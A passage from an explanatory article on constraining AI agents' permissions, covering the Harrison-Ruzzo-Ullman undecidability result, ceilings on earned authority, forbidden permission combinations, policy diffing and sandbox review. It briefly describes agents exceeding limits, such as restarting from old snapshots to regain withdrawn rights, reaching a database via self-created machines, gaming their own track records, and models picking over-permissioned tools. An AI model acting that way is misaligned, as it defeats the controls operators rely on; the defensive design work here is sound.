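4. Each move becomes a command. It checks for the current state and symbol, deletes them, enters the new symbol and gives the new state to the neighbouring subject.
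5. If the head moves past the last cell used so far, the command also creates a new subject.

At most one command can run at any point, so the changes to the matrix match the machine's moves step by step. The right that stands for the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could predict every leak could also determine whether any given Turing machine finishes, and no algorithm can do that.

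Fixing the set of commands does not avoid the problem, because Harrison and colleagues also showed that for one particular set, no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting matrix. Limiting the system's size doesn't help much either. A cloud account has quotas and cannot create subjects forever, so a program could in principle try every possible state. But even without creation commands, the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and the time needed probably grows exponentially.

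### The decidable case and its lesson

An algorithm does exist if every command performs only one operation. A command then cannot create a subject and give it rights in the same step. The shortest route to a leak creates at most one subject, and every other command on it enters a right that was missing. Harrison and colleagues use this to limit m, the number of commands before the one that leaks:

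m ≤ g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1

Here g is the number of different rights, and |S| and |O| are the numbers of subjects and objects at the start. Attach and Borrow each perform one operation, so the example qualifies. With four rights, three subjects and four objects, the limit is 4 × 4 × 5 + 1 = 81. A program could try every sequence up to that length and would find the leak after a single Attach.

Harrison and colleagues considered this case too restricted for real systems, where even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a faulty assumption in the 1976 argument about how hard this case is to compute. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes another exception, a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976, in which the time needed to check for leaks grows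 only in proportion to the system's size.

Designers can therefore still check a particular account, despite the theorem. Harrison and colleagues expected them to work with restricted or individual cases, and the simplest restriction is on the commands an agent can run. If an agent cannot run any command that enters a right, it cannot cause a leak by itself, however long it runs.

This limit works for an agent that only restarts machines, but not for one that repairs firewalls or attaches roles. That agent's requests to change access rules need either a separate check or a person to make them. Microsoft's network agents, for example, could not start the approval process for production writes.

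### Looking for risky combinations of agents

A check can still look for common patterns without predicting every leak. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* proposes such a check for groups of agents, covering two kinds of power that a review of individual permissions can miss. In "gatekeeping", an agent cannot access something itself but can approve access for others. In "composition", an agent benefits from other agents' permissions by influencing those agents.

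The check works as follows:

1. Arrange the company's resources in a tree, from the whole company down through divisions and departments.
2. Draw an arrow from one agent to another if the other reads something that it can write, or if the two can exchange messages. Keep the arrow only if the resources they can use are far enough apart in the tree.
3. Treat each agent as if it also had the permissions of every agent it can reach by following arrows.
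4. Flag any approver that can influence the agent whose access it approves, any agent that can influence its own approver, and any connected agents whose permissions reach two areas that the company wants to keep apart.

The distance between two resources is F × 2^−(2D+1). D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, with the whole company at depth 0, and F ranges from 1 to 2 according to how sensitive the resources are.

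In the paper's invented company, a requesting agent writes a market-risk report and puts evidence in a review queue. An approving agent reads the queue and decides whether to release what the requester asked for. The approver can also read a deployment policy. The report belongs to Finance and the policy to Engineering, both in a division at depth 1. The distance is 1.75 × 2^−3 = 0.21875, exactly the minimum the paper sets for keeping an arrow, so the check reports that the requester can influence the decision. Each agent on its own stays well below the separate 0.5 limit for individual agents, so checking them one at a time would have missed the problem.

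However, whether the check keeps the arrow depends on a permission that has little to do with the decision. If the approver could not read the deployment policy, the greatest distance would fall to 1.75 × 2^−5, or about 0.055. The check would then drop the arrow, even though the requester would still supply the evidence. An administrator could lower the minimum distance and accept more false alarms. For approvals, keeping every arrow regardless of distance would be safer.

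The method also ignores the order of events and requires someone to list which approvals unlock which resources. The paper demonstrates it only on the invented company, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would raise in a real one.

### Authority that shrinks when passed on

A system can make some leaks impossible instead of searching for them. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for running agents that change over time, for example by writing new tools or starting helper agents. Delegating to a helper cannot add permissions, as in the well-formed systems that Surapani and colleagues describe. A new tool changes what the agent can ask for, but not its permissions over existing resources.

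The same principle applies to saved copies of an agent. Suppose an agent saves a snapshot of itself while it may edit the firewall, and an administrator later withdraws that permission. If the agent starts a new copy from the snapshot, the copy receives only the saved permissions that the agent still has, so it cannot edit the firewall. Without this rule, an agent could recover withdrawn permissions by starting a copy from an old snapshot.

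A request can pass only if the agent has permission for the operation, the operation falls within any limit set for the task, and a fixed policy or a person approves it. A person's approval cannot make up for a missing permission, which protects against careless reviewers. Such reviewers seem to be common. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

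Agent libOS gives an agent rights over the objects it creates, since the agent could not use them otherwise. These rights cover only the new object, which is safe for a private file but may not be on a network. For example, firewall rule 1 admits every address in the web subnet, so an agent that is allowed to create machines there, and controls the ones it creates, can connect to the database without changing any rules. An administrator therefore has to consider where an agent may create things as well as what it may change.

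In Zhang's own tests, the software allowed none of 119 unauthorised effects and refused none of 119 legitimate ones. Zhang does not present these as general rates, and even if the tests were a random sample, zero failures in 119 would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 2.5%.

### Ceilings on what an agent can earn

Some operators want to give an agent more freedom as it proves itself, as Malik's incident-repair system does. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, accept this, but only below a ceiling that good performance cannot raise. When a user first authorises an agent, the grant fixes a set B of effects that the agent may ever cause. The monitor later calculates its active permissions as:

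active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ B

The monitor can always reduce the active permissions. It can expand them only if the evidence meets conditions in the grant, and only the user can replace B.

Suppose B allows the repair agent to read everything and edit staging firewalls, but not to attach roles or change access rules. The agent starts with read access. After fifty good repairs, the monitor might activate firewall edits in staging, but the agent could not attach a role even after five hundred.

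Zhang and Zhang argue that an agent's good record shows competence but doesn't show that the agent would resist an instruction planted in a log. The agent may also have produced the record itself, for example by running the tests it passed.

The grant also lists the kinds of change after which it can stay in force, such as a new tool, a different model or a new phase of the task. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent's next request is small. The phase matters because an agent that moves from testing a firewall edit on a copy of the network to applying it on the live network keeps the same model and tools, but its mistakes now affect other people.

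Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot cause any protected effect outside the ceilings users have set. The core of the proof is a chain:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active permissions ⊆ B

It holds if the monitor is always invoked and tamper-proof, helpers receive only permissions within a user's ceiling, and the monitor's description of the request covers everything the action does. The last condition is hard to meet for configuration changes. If the monitor records the firewall edit as "add one rule", the agent can stay below its ceiling and still open the database. The record would have to include "10.0.3.50 can reach the database", which requires calculating reachability. The paper reports no measurements of how the method works in practice.

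### Ceilings on combinations

A ceiling can also forbid combinations of permissions that are acceptable separately. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a few basic permissions and letting it borrow more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. The organisation also lists combinations that no agent may have. The paper's main example is the combination of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel through which the agent can send information out or change something.

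Suppose the repair agent reads customer support tickets, which count as untrusted input, and then gets temporary access to the customer database. It gives up that access and requests a firewall rule that would let it contact an outside address. The system rejects the request. It counts everything the agent has had access to since the session began, because giving up access does not erase what the agent has already read.

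Each borrowed permission uses up part of a budget, and it uses more as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. If the agent has a fraction φ of the items in that combination, the system multiplies the amount used by 1 / (1 − φ). For a combination of three items, the multiplier is 1.5 when the agent has one and 3 when it has two. The language model can see these amounts and choose a route that uses less of the budget, but a separate program enforces the limits in case the model ignores them. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested the idea, and they leave open whether models would respond to the amounts.

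### Comparing the old rules with the new ones

When an agent or engineer proposes a change to the rules, software can calculate what it would newly allow. Let A(old) be the set of requests that the current rules allow and A(new) the set that the proposed rules would allow. Then:

new access = A(new) − A(old)

A change to the access rules adds no access if the new rules allow nothing that the old rules didn't. Progent compares old and new rules this way for tool calls, and AWS IAM Access Analyzer offers a check for new access.

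The result can surprise someone who has read both versions. Suppose a rule lets the repair agent edit firewalls in the environment called "staging". An engineer proposes to let it edit firewalls everywhere except in environments whose names match `prod-.*`. The new version looks careful because it adds a prohibition. A solver might return "edit the firewall in production-7", a name the pattern doesn't match, as would also happen in Microsoft's sample policy.

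NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes software that runs agents in sandboxes and checks their outgoing requests. The software includes a policy prover that compares a policy with a boundary set by the operator, rather than with the policy's previous version. The prover either establishes that the permissions stay inside the boundary or identifies a specific action that would cross it. The check includes permissions that come from connected services.

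For example, an operator might set a boundary that lets an agent read from every environment but write only to staging. The agent's own policy stays within this boundary. Then somebody connects a monitoring service whose standard permissions include changing alerts in every environment. The prover would have to check the policy and the service's permissions together, and could return "change an alert in production" as an action that crosses the boundary.

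An operator can compare the proposed access rules with the previous version, with a fixed boundary, or with both. Comparing them with the previous version flags every expansion of access, however harmless, and somebody has to decide on each one. A reviewer might approve ten small expansions over a year that nobody would have approved together. A fixed boundary would catch that, but would not flag new access inside it.

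Neither comparison catches the role attached to the staging machine if it covers only policies, because the agent's policy and the backup role's policy are both unchanged. The firewall permit doesn't change a policy either. To catch these changes, the check has to compute who can reach what before and after, combining the access rules with the roles on each machine and the paths through the network. It has to run on every change, because a permit that exists for one minute may be enough to copy a database.

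### Rules drafted by a language model

OpenShell also lets an agent propose changes to its sandbox's policy, and a person can review them from outside the sandbox. NVIDIA says the reviewer sees the reason given, the program requesting access and the destination. For web requests, the summary can include the method and path, so the reviewer can tell whether a request would read from a code repository or write to it. If the agent supplies the reason, the reviewer should give it little weight, since an agent that has misunderstood its task will give a mistaken reason.

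Some changes need more than approval of the agent's proposal. If a hostname resolves to an internal or private address, OpenShell keeps blocking the connection until a developer explicitly adds that address. On the example network, an agent might propose access to a harmless-sounding hostname that resolves to the database machine. If a reviewer approved the name without looking up its address, OpenShell would still block the connection.

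NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* also distinguishes between settings that are fixed when the sandbox is created and settings that can change while the agent runs. Fixing some settings limits what a mistaken approval can change during a task.

Tests give mixed evidence about how well models draft access rules. AWS permissions were GPT-4o's weakest area in Jouini's Terraform test, though newer models probably do better. Progent's results were encouraging, but its solver does not check the model's first draft.

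Models also tend to use more authority than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 models chose a tool with excessive permissions more than 30% of the time, even though a more limited tool would have been enough.

Tests of a draft should include requests that it must refuse. Otherwise, a draft that is too broad may go unnoticed because every legitimate request succeeds, whereas one that is too narrow stops the agent from finishing its task. If the task is to cut staging off from the database, the rules should allow the agent to delete firewall rule 2 but refuse requests to delete rule 1, add a permit to the database or attach a role to a machine. A person should write these four requests, rather than the model that drafted the rules, and a program can run them against every draft.
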